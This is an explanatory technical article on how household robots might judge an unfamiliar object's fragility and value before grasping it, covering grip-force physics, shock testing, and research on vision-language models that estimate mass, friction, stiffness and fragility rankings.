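# Judging how fragile and how valuable an unfamiliar object is before handling it

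## The problem and the quantities that define it

Robots in homes, shops and laboratories have to handle objects that nobody described to them in advance. Before touching one, a robot needs to estimate how easily the object breaks and how much it would matter if it did. Robotics, materials science and packaging engineering offer ways to measure fragility, while the object's value depends on the people who own or use it.

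Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cardboard box from the back of a shelf, and a vase it has never seen stands in front of the box. The robot can reach around the vase, slide it aside or lift it out of the way. Reaching around it could knock it over, and lifting it means squeezing it between two fingers. The person who asked for the box did not mention the vase, which is why such vases are a stock example in AI safety research on side effects.

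An object's fragility does not determine its value. An unfamiliar vase may be thin porcelain or painted plastic, and it may have come from a discount store or from somebody's grandmother. A cheap wine glass breaks under a light knock, but its owner replaces it the same week for very little money. A bronze bowl that a family has kept for four generations will survive a fall onto the carpet, but the family would mind for years if it were thrown out. A robot that judged value by fragility would take too much care with the glass and too little with the bowl.

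Fragility is how easily a given kind of load, such as squeezing, impact, heat or liquid, damages an object. An object's value is how much its damage or loss would matter to the people concerned, whether or not it has a price. Both are used to calculate the expected loss, which is the sum, over the things the object might be, of probability times chance of damage times value. The choice between acting, testing, asking and leaving the object alone depends on this expected loss.

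What counts as damage also depends on the object's value. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Mechanical-Shock Fragility of Products, Using Shock Machines* (1999), a procedure from an American standards organization, counts a product as damaged if its appearance has changed unacceptably, even if it still works. Whether a scratch on the bronze bowl is unacceptable is for the family to decide and can't be determined by testing the material.

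### How hard to squeeze

A two-finger gripper holds an object up by friction. The object slips if the force is too low and cracks, dents or crumples if it is too high. The minimum lifting force is the smallest grip force that lifts the object without slip, measured as the sum of both fingers' normal forces (the parts of their push at right angles to the surface). The damage threshold is the smallest force, in a given grasp, that permanently damages the object. The safe force range lies between these two values.

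Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024), in *DeliGrasp*, a study of robots picking up delicate things, derive the lower limit from a balance of forces. Let F be the two fingers' normal forces added together, m the object's mass, g the acceleration of free fall (9.81 m/s²) and μ the coefficient of friction between fingers and object. Friction can carry at most μF. The object stays up if that is at least its weight, mg, so the minimum lifting force is

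F = mg/μ

Suppose a 0.3 kg container, which weighs 2.9 N, crushes at a grip force of 8 N. If μ is 0.6, a grip of 4.9 N is enough to lift it, so a robot that aims for 6 N has a margin against both dropping and crushing it. A robot that wrongly assumes μ = 0.3, perhaps because the surface looks glossy, calculates that it needs 9.8 N and crushes the container. A person making the same error would think they were being careful, because assuming a surface is slippery helps avoid drops.

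Sometimes there is no safe range. If μ were below about 0.37, holding this container up would take more than 8 N, and the same happens at μ = 0.6 if it holds more than expected and weighs half a kilogram. In either case, the robot has to support the container from below or leave it. The formula assumes a slow lift. An upward acceleration a raises the required force to m(g + a)/μ, so accelerating the container upward at 2 m/s² takes 5.9 N instead of 4.9 N.

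Neither m nor μ is visible. Xie and colleagues conservatively assume that μ is 0.33 for every object. They list an empty paper cup that weighs 3.6 g and needs 0.11 N, and a water-filled cup of the same width that weighs 106 g and needs 3.12 N, about 28 times as much force. The damage to avoid also changes, from creasing the empty cup to spilling the full one.

Friction poses a different problem because μ depends on both surfaces in contact, not on the object alone. In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model (which takes images and text and answers in text) a picture of an opened 236 g box of crackers and asked for a grip force. The model estimated μ at about 0.6 and gave a force of 5.5 N, which crushed the box. About 2 N would have been enough. With μ = 0.6 the formula gives only 3.9 N, so the model seems to have added a margin on top of a bad estimate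 of μ. The gripper was the larger problem. Its compliant fingers bent to fit whatever they held, and the effective μ was above 1 for most of the 129 objects that Shang and colleagues measured. The model treated glass as slippery, so it estimated 3.6 to 7.0 N for a champagne glass that needed 1.0 N.

A robot can find the lower end of the range by trial. Shang and colleagues gripped each object at 0.25 N, lifted it slowly, and closed the fingers by about 2 mm whenever it slipped. They took the force at which slipping stopped as the lower end. The upper end can't be measured as harmlessly, because the only direct way to learn what force breaks an object is to break it. A manufacturer can sacrifice a few specimens, but a robot handling the only vase of its kind has to infer the damage threshold from other evidence.

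Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *ManiPhysicsBench*, computed both ends for a set of everyday objects. For each grasp that a simulated robot made, they built a mechanical model from the object's shape and from published data on its material, then raised the load until the model cracked or permanently deformed. They report force per finger, so the totals below are double their figures.

| Object | Minimum lifting force (N) | Median damage threshold (N) | Ratio |
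|---|---|---|---|
| Takeaway paper cup | 1.15 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Egg | 0.85 | 10.1 | 12 |
| Boiled potato | 1.25 | 16.3 | 13 |
| Cherry tomato | 1.14 | 22.0 | 19 |
| Strawberry | 0.30 | 12.8 | 42 |
| Plum | 1.04 | 64.7 | 62 |
| Plastic portion cup | 0.02 | 3.2 | 133 |
| Walnut | 0.20 | 127 | 650 |

Most of these ranges are wider than people might guess. An egg tolerates about twelve times the force needed to handle it. The portion cup has the lowest damage threshold, but it weighs so little that a robot whose estimates are off by a constant factor is safer handling the cup than the egg. A robot whose force control is off by a fixed 3 N is safer handling the egg. These are calculations, and Park and colleagues write that their damage predictions still need testing on physical robots. They did check the eggshell model against breaking loads from separate laboratory tests not used to fit it, and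 its predictions came within 8 to 21 percent.

The values also vary a good deal around the medians. The portion cup's threshold depends strongly on where the fingers press, so a single number for the cup would be misleading. This is why the definition specifies a given grasp.

The damage threshold also depends on what counts as damage. The egg's 10.1 N is the force at which the shell first cracks, on its inner surface under the finger pad. In laboratory tests, half-eggshells broke outright only at about 50 N on the sharp end, 46 N on the blunt end and 35 N around the middle. Those loads came from one side, so a two-finger squeeze would total twice as much. The first crack matters to a grocer, because US grading rules exclude an egg with even a hairline crack from grades AA, A and B, but it doesn't matter to somebody about to make an omelette. The same egg therefore has thresholds seven to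 ten times apart, depending on who owns it and what they want it for.

### Soft, hard, strong and tough

Everyday speech confuses several properties that engineers distinguish, as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' reference page *Mechanical Properties* notes. Stiffness is resistance to elastic deformation, which disappears when the load is removed. DoITPoMS's *Introduction to Mechanical Properties of Materials*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, defines stiffness as the ratio of stress (force per unit area) to strain (relative change in length). Hardness is resistance to a permanent local mark, such as a dent or a scratch. Strength is the stress a material can resist without failing. Toughness is the energy it can absorb before it fractures.

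Fragility differs from all of these because it belongs to a whole object under a particular load, and it depends on shape and wall thickness as well as on the material. By the values Park and colleagues use, eggshell is about 100,000 times as stiff as strawberry flesh, yet the egg and the strawberry have nearly the same damage threshold, 10.1 N and 12.8 N.

The egg and the strawberry differ in how much warning they give before they fail. Dividing strength by stiffness gives the strain at which each material fails, which is less than 0.1 percent for eggshell and about 17 percent for strawberry flesh. A finger pressing on the strawberry can feel it give well before it is damaged, while a finger pressing on the egg feels almost no give before the shell cracks. A porcelain vase would behave like the egg.

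### Other loads

An object can withstand one kind of load and be easily damaged by another. A hardback book survives a fall that would break a wine glass, but spilled coffee ruins only the book. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for household robots that models this difference. Every object starts with a "health" of 100, which each kind of load can reduce. Heat does damage above one temperature and cold below another. These limits and the rate of damage depend on the material, so a saucepan has a high upper limit and a plastic toy has a low one. Liquid does damage once enough of it touches a part that cannot tolerate it, as when water reaches a laptop.

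For mechanical loads, Balaji and colleagues split the contact forces on an object into a component along its acceleration, F∥, and a component at right angles to it, F⊥. The first is large in a collision. The second is large in a steady squeeze, where forces are high but the object hardly moves. The damage in each time step is then

damage = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − threshold, 0)

Here α and β set how sensitive the object is to impact and to squeezing, and Λ sets how fast damage builds up past the threshold. Brittle objects get a low threshold and a high Λ. A paper cup gets a larger β than α because squeezing damages it more easily than dropping does. The scheme takes little compute and covers several kinds of damage. Park and colleagues point out that people have to assign the damage criteria by hand, and that the result is the same wherever the fingers press on the object.

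The fragility of the vase on the shelf depends on what the robot plans to do, so no single number covers every plan. The robot needs to estimate how much squeezing the vase can withstand if it plans to lift it, or what happens when the vase tips over and lands if it plans to reach past it.

### Impact, in multiples of g

For that second case, packaging engineers express a product's fragility as the largest deceleration it can withstand without damage, in multiples of g. The inertial forces on the product's parts are proportional to its deceleration, so a product that decelerates at 100 g has to bear forces a hundred times its own weight.

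An object that falls from a height h lands at a speed v, where v² = 2gh. If it slows evenly to a stop over a distance d, its deceleration is v²/2d, which equals g × h/d. A fall of 0.5 m that ends within 5 mm therefore produces a deceleration of about 100 g. Stopping over five centimeters of foam would reduce this to 10 g, and a stone floor that stops the object within half a millimeter would raise it to 1,000 g. The landing surface matters as much as the height of the fall, and a robot can often choose the surface even when it can't change the object.

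Peak deceleration alone is too crude a measure, however, because the duration of the shock also matters. Lieberman (1991), in *An Alternative Method for Determining the Damage Boundary Curve*, illustrates this with a hypothetical television set. It has one delicate component that naturally vibrates at 20 cycles per second and breaks when its own acceleration reaches 100 g. If the shock is long and flat, the component swings and overshoots, so a shock of only 50 g to the set is enough to break it. If the shock is very short, the component barely has time to respond. Damage then depends on the velocity change, which is the speed before impact plus the rebound speed. Below about 7.8 m/s, the component survives however high the peak.

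Plotting peak deceleration against velocity change gives the damage boundary curve. For flat-topped shocks, the curve is close to a rectangular corner because damage requires both a velocity change above one critical value and a deceleration above another. For example, the impact from the 0.5 m fall reaches 100 g, twice the television's critical deceleration, but it lasts only about 3 milliseconds, and the velocity change is 3.1 m/s if the set does not bounce. The component is therefore undamaged under Lieberman's model.

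The ASTM procedure finds the two critical values by experiment. A technician fastens the product to a carriage, drops the carriage to produce a short shock, and inspects the product. If it is intact, the technician repeats the test with slightly stronger shocks until the product is damaged. The critical velocity change is usually the midpoint between the last shock the product survived and the one that damaged it. A second series, with longer flat-topped shocks, finds the critical deceleration in the same way. ASTM suggests steps of 5 g for most products but considers them unacceptable for high-value ones, so the product's value affects how cautiously the tester proceeds even in this purely mechanical test. ASTM also recommends tests in several directions, since most products are more fragile in some orientations than in others.

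This test is of limited use to a robot because it destroys the object it measures, so it yields figures for a product line but not for a unique vase. The carriage also shakes the whole product through a fixture shaped like its packaging. This imitates a parcel falling off a van fairly well, but not a vase whose rim hits the edge of a shelf, because that impact concentrates the load on one small spot. For such impacts, a fragility figure in g is at best a rough guide.

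### Where a robot's estimates come from

A robot in front of the vase can use camera images, language models and contact. Images show the vase's size, shape and surface. A language model can add what people have written about vases, including what they are made of and why people keep them. Contact means probing, which is touching, pressing or partly lifting the object to learn about it.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Developers train VLMs on enormous collections of images and accompanying text, so the models associate how a thing looks with what people say about its material, weight and use. Examples include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Shang and colleagues used. When someone shows a VLM a picture and asks for a grip force, it returns a number, and separate software has to close the robot's fingers.

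A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers often make one by joining a VLM to a second network that produces actions. One VLA that Park and colleagues retrained plans sixteen time steps at a time, using seven numbers per step to describe the arm's motion and the gripper's opening.

*Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that deal with the physical world, classifies these systems by their output, which is the distinction that matters for handling a vase. A VLM's estimate can be read before anything moves. If it describes the vase as thin porcelain and proposes 15 N, a person or another program can reject that force. A VLA need not output any estimate of fragility, and whatever it has learned about fragility shows only in how it moves.

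A VLA of this kind sends the gripper a position to close to, not a force to apply. Force arises when the object keeps the fingers from reaching that position. With the controller setting that Park and colleagues used, each finger nominally applies 1 N for every millimeter its target lies inside the object. If both fingers have targets 5 mm inside an egg's shell, they apply a total of 10 N, the force at which the egg begins to crack.

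## Estimating an object's physical properties from images

The grip-force formula needs the vase's mass and its friction against the fingers. A photograph shows color, texture and outline, plus distance if the camera has a depth sensor, but not mass or friction. Most systems that estimate physical properties from images therefore predict what each part of the object is made of, then give that part the density, stiffness or friction typical of the material. This works fairly well for mass. There are very few real measurements for testing the friction and hardness estimates, and these systems don't estimate the force that would break the object.

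### From pixels to numbers

Methods for this task are usually compared with NeRF2Physics (Zhai and colleagues, 2024), which builds a 3D model of the object from many photographs. A language model proposes candidate materials, and a network called CLIP converts both their names and the appearance of each point on the 3D model into lists of numbers that the software can compare. Each point gets an average of the candidates' properties, weighted by how well they match it, and adding up density over the estimated volume gives the mass. *VoMP* (Dagli, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) timed this slow process at about 24 minutes per object.

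*PhysGS* (Chopra, Liang and colleagues, 2025) prompts a VLM directly to estimate a physical property. A segmentation program first divides each photograph into parts. For every part, GPT-5 receives three pictures side by side: the whole object, the object with the part marked, and the part alone. It returns a material, an estimate of the property, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The same part appears in photographs from many angles, and GPT-5's answers for it don't always agree.

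Bayesian updating combines them. Each candidate material i starts with a score αᵢ, and every answer that names the material adds its confidence p, multiplied by a constant λ:

new αᵢ = starting αᵢ + λ × (sum of p over the answers that name i)

The probability of a material is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Suppose the candidates for the vase are porcelain and plastic, both start at 1, and λ is 1. Two views give porcelain, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and a third gives plastic with 0.5. The scores are then 2.5 and 1.5, so the probability of porcelain is 2.5/4, or about 63 percent. For each material, the software also averages the property estimates, weighting each by its confidence. If the two porcelain answers came with densities of 2,300 and 2,500 kg/m³, the average is about 2,390. Finally, the software recolors the photographs by material and uses them to build a 3D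 model made of many small translucent blobs, called Gaussian splats, each with a material and its properties.

*PhysVGGT* (Paul, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works without the 3D model and without a VLM at the time of use. Its network takes one photograph and, in 0.13 seconds, estimates friction, hardness, Young's modulus (stiffness) and density at every pixel, plus the whole object's mass. Most of the network is an existing 1.26-billion-parameter model trained to recover 3D shape from images. Paul and colleagues left that part unchanged and trained about 32 million parameters on top of it.

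Training such a network requires a correct value for every pixel, and nobody has measured these values. Paul and colleagues instead used a VLM to generate labels for 8,213 objects from Amazon's catalogue. The VLM chose one of 12 materials and a hardness range for each part, and a second pass over all the views together corrected contradictions by majority vote. Software then calculated Young's modulus from the hardness with an empirical rule and looked up density and friction in a reference table. So for these four properties, the network learned to reproduce the output of a VLM and a table. Only the mass labels came from the catalogue, which lists weights for 7,326 of the products.

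Another weakness of the friction labels for a robot is that a table with one coefficient per material ignores the gripper. The gripper mattered more than the material in the measurements by Shang and colleagues.

### Mass

This work often uses three measures of error in mass estimates. The mean error is in kilograms. The typical factor is how many times too high or too low an estimate usually is (the exponential of the average error in the logarithm of mass). The average ratio is the smaller of the true and estimated masses divided by the larger, averaged across objects, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 means off by a factor of two.

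The standard test uses 100 products from the same Amazon catalogue, with the listed weights as the truth.

| Method | Figures from | Mean error (kg) | Typical factor | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF2Physics | Chopra and colleagues | 8.73 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| PhysGS | Chopra and colleagues | 8.25 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| VoMP | Dagli and colleagues | 8.43 | 1.9 | 0.58 |
| PhysVGGT | Paul and colleagues | 4.73 | 1.8 | 0.66 |

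PhysGS has a 5 percent lower mean error than NeRF2Physics, but the factor by which its estimates typically miss the true mass is clearly worse. Half the products in the full catalogue weigh more than 12.7 kg, so a few heavy pieces of furniture can dominate an average in kilograms, whereas a cushion and a sofa count equally when errors are measured as factors. The Bayesian updating also had mixed results. When Chopra and colleagues switched it on for another 100 products, the mean error fell from 9.73 to 9.19 kg, but the average ratio worsened from 0.56 to 0.54. The baselines also vary between papers, with Dagli and colleagues reporting a mean error of 12.7 kg for NeRF2Physics on this benchmark.

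PhysVGGT does best, apparently because it learns mass directly from thousands of product weights instead of first estimating the material. When Paul and colleagues calculated mass from the same network's density map and an estimate of volume, both uncertain, the mean error more than doubled, to 10.3 kg. The training and test products came from the same shop, but no product appears in both sets. On a separate collection of household products, PhysVGGT was typically off by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the median human guesser and 1.4 for the combined guesses of several people.

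Wall thickness is one of those uncertain guesses. It always has to be inferred, because a photograph of a closed box or an opaque vase shows only the outside of the wall. In *SiPhy*, a system that works from a single photograph, Le, Kwon and colleagues (2026) were surprised to find that the predicted material was only weakly related to mass. They had GPT-4 adjust the thickness instead, after the software had classified each object as heavy or light. The mean error fell from 18.9 to 15.6 kg for heavy objects but rose from 2.1 to 3.6 kg for light ones.

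Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, used a phone that also records depth to film about 300 small objects, because household robots rarely lift anything as large as furniture. The objects weigh from about 1 g to 5 kg, with a median of 80 g. The team weighed most of them on a digital scale accurate to 0.3 g and took the other masses from manufacturers' specifications. This is by far the best set of real measurements behind any of the methods here.

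PhysQuantAgent gives a VLM video frames, without training it, and lets it choose among three aids: a box around the target object, the object's width and height written on the image, or a cross-section drawn by an image generator. The best aid raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average ratio from 0.72 to 0.75, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.78 to 0.81 with aids. Switching to the newer model improved the ratio more than adding aids did. Both models scored above NeRF2Physics even without aids, and five to ten frames worked better than fifteen.

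An average ratio of 0.81 means that the estimate is usually within about a quarter of the true mass. The minimum lifting force is proportional to mass, and the narrowest safe force range that Park and colleagues computed, for a paper cup, spans a factor of 6, so an error of a quarter rarely matters by itself, but larger errors do. When Yokomizo and colleagues used NeRF2Physics's estimate to set a robot arm's grip in a demonstration, the grip was too weak to lift the object.

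### Friction and hardness

There is much less data on friction and hardness. The standard dataset, from NeRF2Physics, covers 15 household objects, with hardness readings at 31 points on 11 of them and friction readings at 6 points on 6 of them. The hardness readings use the Shore scales, which are based on how far a spring-loaded tip sinks into a surface. Engineers designed those scales for rubber and plastic, so glass and porcelain both score at or near the top, and even a perfectly accurate reading would hardly help to tell them apart.

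Chopra and colleagues report a mean hardness error of 12.7 points for PhysGS, compared with 34.3 for NeRF2Physics and 32.8 for GPT-4V, an older vision-language model. For the friction coefficient, the mean error was 0.131 for PhysGS and 0.155 for NeRF2Physics. Paul and colleagues later report errors of 7.1 points for hardness and 0.102 for friction with PhysVGGT, which would make it the most accurate on both properties.

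When they ran PhysGS themselves, however, its hardness error was 34.8 points, nearly three times what its own developers had found, and its friction error was 0.218. NeRF2Physics also did worse, with a hardness error of 66.2. Neither paper explains the gap. Different VLM versions or prompts could have caused it, and with only 31 measurement points, a few misidentified materials can change the average a lot.

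Six friction readings are too few to show which method is better. Paul and colleagues trained their network four times in short runs on 2,000 objects, changing only the random starting point, and the average ratio for friction ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. Their main reported figure is 0.83 and the PhysGS developers reported 0.81, a difference much smaller than that spread. Paul and colleagues also used these same readings to compare design choices, such as which loss function to use, which tends to inflate the final design's score.

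On 30 fabrics with measured bending stiffness, *PhysGS* reached an average ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5 asked a plain question. On photographs of floors and ground surfaces, where the target was the average friction for each kind of surface, the two were nearly equal at 0.783 and 0.779. *PhysGS* cuts each picture into parts, which can't add much when the picture shows a single material such as carpet.

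Paul and colleagues then turn their estimates into a map of the minimum grip force, using mg/2μ for each finger, which is half the total in the formula for minimum lifting force. PhysVGGT's estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.8 for the mass of catalogue products and 1.2 for friction. If both errors push the force in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 2.2. That's tolerable for an egg, which can take twelve times its minimum lifting force, but risky for a paper cup. For two pieces of furniture, the map gives more than 250 N per finger on the slick legs. It doesn't include an upper limit on force, so it can't show whether a thin leg would survive that grip.

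### Stiffness, and what is inside

A robot that squeezes a flowerpot should know whether the pot contains soil. VoMP, a method by Dagli and colleagues, is meant to estimate material properties throughout an object's volume. It takes a 3D model, fills it with small cubes called voxels, and renders it from many directions. An image network extracts features from each picture, and every voxel, including those deep inside, gets the average of the features at the places where it projects into the pictures. A second network turns these averages into Young's modulus, Poisson's ratio (how much a material bulges sideways when compressed) and density. A last step restricts the three values to combinations that real materials have, learned from about 100,000 examples in materials databases.

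Given a plant in a pot, VoMP assigned the inside of the pot the properties of soil, although no picture showed it. This was a sensible guess based on what pots in the training data contained. VoMP cannot tell whether an opaque vase is empty or half full of water, because both look the same from outside.

VoMP scored well on its published test, but the test labels came from a VLM rather than from measurements. On 166 test objects with 4.9 million labeled points, its density estimates were off by 9 percent on average, compared with 104 percent for NeRF2Physics. Its average logarithmic error for stiffness was 0.38, compared with 2.80. The VLM labeled each part using a picture of the part and its surface texture, the material's name, and the property ranges of similar materials. VoMP's training labels were made the same way, so a high score means that its estimates match the output of that procedure.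 NeRF2Physics was not trained on such labels, so part of its larger error may reflect differences from the labels rather than from the objects' true properties. Paul and colleagues note that no benchmark offers measured stiffness or density for this kind of map. VoMP was tested against real measurements only for mass, which Dagli and colleagues estimated by multiplying its average density by the object's known volume. Its lead over NeRF2Physics on that test was small.

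Scores on artificial data can be misleading. *What a Drop Reveals* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on simulated videos of falling objects to estimate stiffness, then tested them on 80 videos of 16 real objects. The networks that tracked motion in three dimensions, using estimated depth, were the most accurate in simulation and the least accurate on real drops. Across eight versions, the ranking in simulation was nearly the reverse of the ranking on real videos. VoMP's labels are not simulated videos, so this doesn't show that VoMP's ranking is wrong, but it is a good reason to want real measurements before relying on VoMP when handling something fragile.

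### Strength

None of PhysVGGT's five outputs is strength, and Dagli and colleagues list yield strength as an addition for future versions of VoMP. Stiffness is not a substitute for strength, because the strength of glass and ceramics depends heavily on flaws.

Fracture mechanics makes this precise. A brittle material with a surface flaw of depth a fails at a stress of roughly

σ = K/√(πa)

where K is the material's fracture toughness, its resistance to a growing crack. A correction for the shape of the flaw, usually between about 0.7 and 1.1, is left out here. For ordinary glass, K is about 0.75 MPa√m. With a flaw 0.05 mm deep, πa is 0.000157 m, its square root is 0.0125, and the glass fails at about 60 MPa. With a flaw 0.5 mm deep, it fails at about 19 MPa. A scratch ten times as deep leaves the glass with less than a third of its strength.

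The two glasses may well look alike in a photograph. PhysVGGT works with images 518 pixels across, so if a vase 25 cm tall fills the picture, each pixel covers about half a millimeter. The smaller flaw is a tenth of a pixel deep and the larger about one pixel, but that depth runs away from the camera, and the visible line on the surface can be far narrower than a pixel. A sharper camera and the right lighting would reveal some scratches, but not one on the inside of an opaque vase or on the side facing the wall.

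Even a perfectly accurate PhysVGGT would return practically the same five numbers for a scratched glass and an intact one, even if their strengths differed by a factor of three. The two glasses have the same mass, density and stiffness, and practically the same hardness and friction. Tempered glass presents the same problem, because it is about four times as strong as ordinary glass of the same thickness but looks and weighs the same.

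Wall thickness adds to the uncertainty. When a fingertip bends a thin wall, the stress is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, so a wall half as thick cracks at a quarter of the force. A vase with half the wall thickness and the deeper flaw therefore has a damage threshold nearly 13 times lower than its twin. It also weighs about half as much, which halves the minimum lifting force, so the ratio of damage threshold to lifting force is about 6 times smaller. If the twin's ratio is 5, the thinner vase has no safe force range for a two-finger grip.

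No published method seems to use a photograph to predict the force at which an everyday object breaks, though several lines of work come close. For a dataset called PhysObjects, people rated how fragile pictured household objects look, but these ratings don't give a breaking force. Park and colleagues compute damage thresholds with a physics solver, but only for objects whose shape and material are already known. Shang and colleagues measured only the minimum lifting force. *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* (2025) describes a gripper that checks whether a planned grip stays below the object's limit, but in its demonstration the experimenters simply set that limit to 10 N.

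Peng and colleagues come closest to estimating fragility. Besides stiffness, their system estimates yield stress, the stress at which a material starts to deform permanently, from a video of the object hitting the floor. Their score combines the errors in stiffness and yield stress, but counts yield stress only for drops hard enough to cause permanent deformation. By this score, the system's estimates were off by a factor of roughly 5. GPT-6 Astra, a recent vision-language model, was off by a factor of about 18 when given a single image and 13 when given the video. The reference yield stresses are uncertain because they came from matching simulations to the videos. Pulling apart samples cut from eight of the objects largely confirmed the reference stiffness values but could not check the yield stresses.

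Porcelain cracks before it yields, so yield stress is the wrong quantity to estimate for the vase. The robot would also have to drop the vase to get the video the method needs.

### How far to trust the confidence

If the robot can't get a reliable number, it could at least use a reliable statement of how uncertain the number is. PhysVGGT and VoMP return single values with no uncertainty attached, and PhysQuantAgent asks for one answer in kilograms. PhysGS is the exception. For each material, it splits the variance of a property into two terms:

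total variance = V + V/κ

V is the expected spread within the material, since porcelain varies in density. V/κ is the uncertainty about the average. Each new answer increases κ by its confidence p, so V/κ shrinks as photographs accumulate. If κ starts at 1, twenty answers with a confidence of 0.9 each raise it to 19.

Chopra and colleagues call these uncertainties calibrated, which means that estimates given with 80 percent confidence should be right about 80 percent of the time. Checking this requires comparing the stated uncertainties with measured errors, and they don't report such a comparison. They do show that uncertainty is higher in cluttered outdoor scenes, where the segmentation program drew poor boundaries. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the uncertainties are reliable for an object with clear boundaries, such as a vase alone on a shelf.

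The update is also likely to be overconfident, because it treats each answer as separate evidence when all the answers come from one VLM looking at one surface. Suppose the vase is plastic with a convincing porcelain glaze, and the VLM answers porcelain with a confidence of 0.8 for every view. With the starting scores used above, ten views put the probability of porcelain at 90 percent and fifty views put it at 98 percent, although the forty extra pictures of the same glaze add almost no information. *Phys2Real* (2025), a robotics project in which GPT-5 repeatedly estimated an object's center of mass, had the same problem. The spread of the answers was a poor guide to the error because the model could be "confidently wrong", so the researchers averaged the uncertainty that GPT-5 itself stated. Only measurements could show whether that stated uncertainty is calibrated for the material of a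 vase.

A clear acrylic tumbler can be hard to tell from a glass one in a photograph, but it has about half the density and a small fraction of the stiffness, and it will probably survive a fall that shatters the glass one. The experiments on PhysGS, PhysVGGT and PhysQuantAgent include no matched glass and acrylic pairs, so they don't show how often the methods confuse the two. The evidence on transparent objects in general is thin and mixed. Le and colleagues show SiPhy getting two transparent objects right and a reflective one wrong, but they still list transparent objects among the difficult cases. Yokomizo and colleagues found that laser pulses from the phone's depth sensor can pass straight through glass, which makes the sensor overestimate the distance and can make the size written onto the picture badly wrong.

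When the material is ambiguous, SiPhy averages over the candidates, so an even split between glass at 2,500 kg/m³ and acrylic at 1,200 kg/m³ gives 1,850 kg/m³, the density of neither. That is a reasonable hedge for mass, since the estimate can't be wildly wrong. Other systems choose a single answer. Xiang and colleagues define the output of physical perception as the single most probable value. *Analytic Dynamics* (2026) prompts GPT-5.5 for an object's material parameters and instructs it to choose the most likely material when the picture is ambiguous. The formula in *PhysGS* keeps both possibilities and their probabilities, which a calculation of expected loss needs.

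Suppose an object on a shelf has a 60 percent chance of being acrylic and a 40 percent chance of being glass, and that a fall would break it 5 percent of the time if it is acrylic and 90 percent of the time if it is glass. The chance that a fall would break it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 39 percent. A robot that assumes the object is acrylic, because that is more likely, would estimate the chance at 5 percent.

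## Asking language models how an object should be handled

People have written a great deal about fragile objects such as vases, whereas a photograph of a vase doesn't show how much force would break it. Writers of packing guides recommend wrapping each glass separately, cooks note in recipes that raspberries bruise, and buyers complain about cups that arrived in pieces. A language model learns to predict the next word of such text, and it predicts better if it associates "shattered" with "porcelain" but not with "dumbbell". A vision-language model also links these words to how objects look.

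Writing about how to handle objects rarely mentions forces. People write "hold it gently" and hardly ever "hold it at 2 N", and nobody has published the right force for a particular robot's fingers on a particular vase. A language model should therefore be better at judging which of two objects needs more care than at estimating how much force to use on either.

Robot training doesn't seem to add to this knowledge. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) used simple linear formulas to recover properties such as fragility and mass from the internal activations of seven VLAs. The formulas worked less well on the language-processing part of a VLA than on the VLM it came from.

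### Ranking objects by fragility

*Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduces PhysObjects, a dataset that combines about 40,000 human judgments with 417,000 labels generated automatically from the objects' categories. The human judgments came from 573 people paid online to judge photographs of household objects. For fragility, they compared two objects and picked the one they would handle more carefully to avoid breaking it. Three people judged each pair, and at least two of them agreed on 94 percent of the fragility pairs, but all three agreed on only 53 percent.

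Gao and colleagues used the human judgments and the automatic labels to fine-tune InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, which means that they trained it further on this smaller, specialized dataset. A VLM produces words, and a ranking needs a score. They therefore asked "Is this object fragile?" about each object and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

s = p(yes)/p(no)

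The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs, then gives the probability that a person would call object 1 more fragile than object 2:

P = s₁/(s₁ + s₂)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for the vase and 0.2 for a bronze bowl. Each score is the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no", so the scores are 4 and 0.25, and the probability P that the vase ranks above the bowl is 4/4.25, or 94 percent. Training adjusts the VLM until these probabilities fit the comparisons in the dataset. Multiplying every score by ten would leave every P unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the ratios between scores, and adding more of them could not establish that the vase cracks at, say, 20 N.

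Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the majority on the fragility pairs from 78.4 to 94.6 percent. A language model given only category names, such as "vase" and "bowl", agreed on 64.9 percent, and chance would give 50, so seeing the particular object evidently helped. The test was small, though. Gao and colleagues started with 57 pairs and dropped those without a clear winner, and the percentages match 29, 35 and 24 correct answers out of 37. Changing the question to "Is this object easily breakable?" lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 83.8 percent.

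This is accuracy at predicting people's opinions, and opinions about fragility combine different loads, such as squeezing and dropping. Park and colleagues calculate that a plastic portion cup fails at a grip force of 3.2 N and an egg at 10.1 N. Most people would probably still handle the egg more carefully, because they are thinking about dropping it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their model's outputs don't correspond to real physical quantities, so the model can't be used to determine whether an object is too heavy for a robot to lift.

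A ranking of objects is enough for some jobs. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to plan robot tasks, such as finding a metal container that can hold water, and let it query a VLM about the objects in view. A human judge accepted 88 percent of the plans for 51 tasks when GPT-4 could query the fine-tuned InstructBLIP, compared with 57 percent with the original version and 33 percent with no VLM. A robot clearing a shelf could use the same ranking to decide which object to leave until last.

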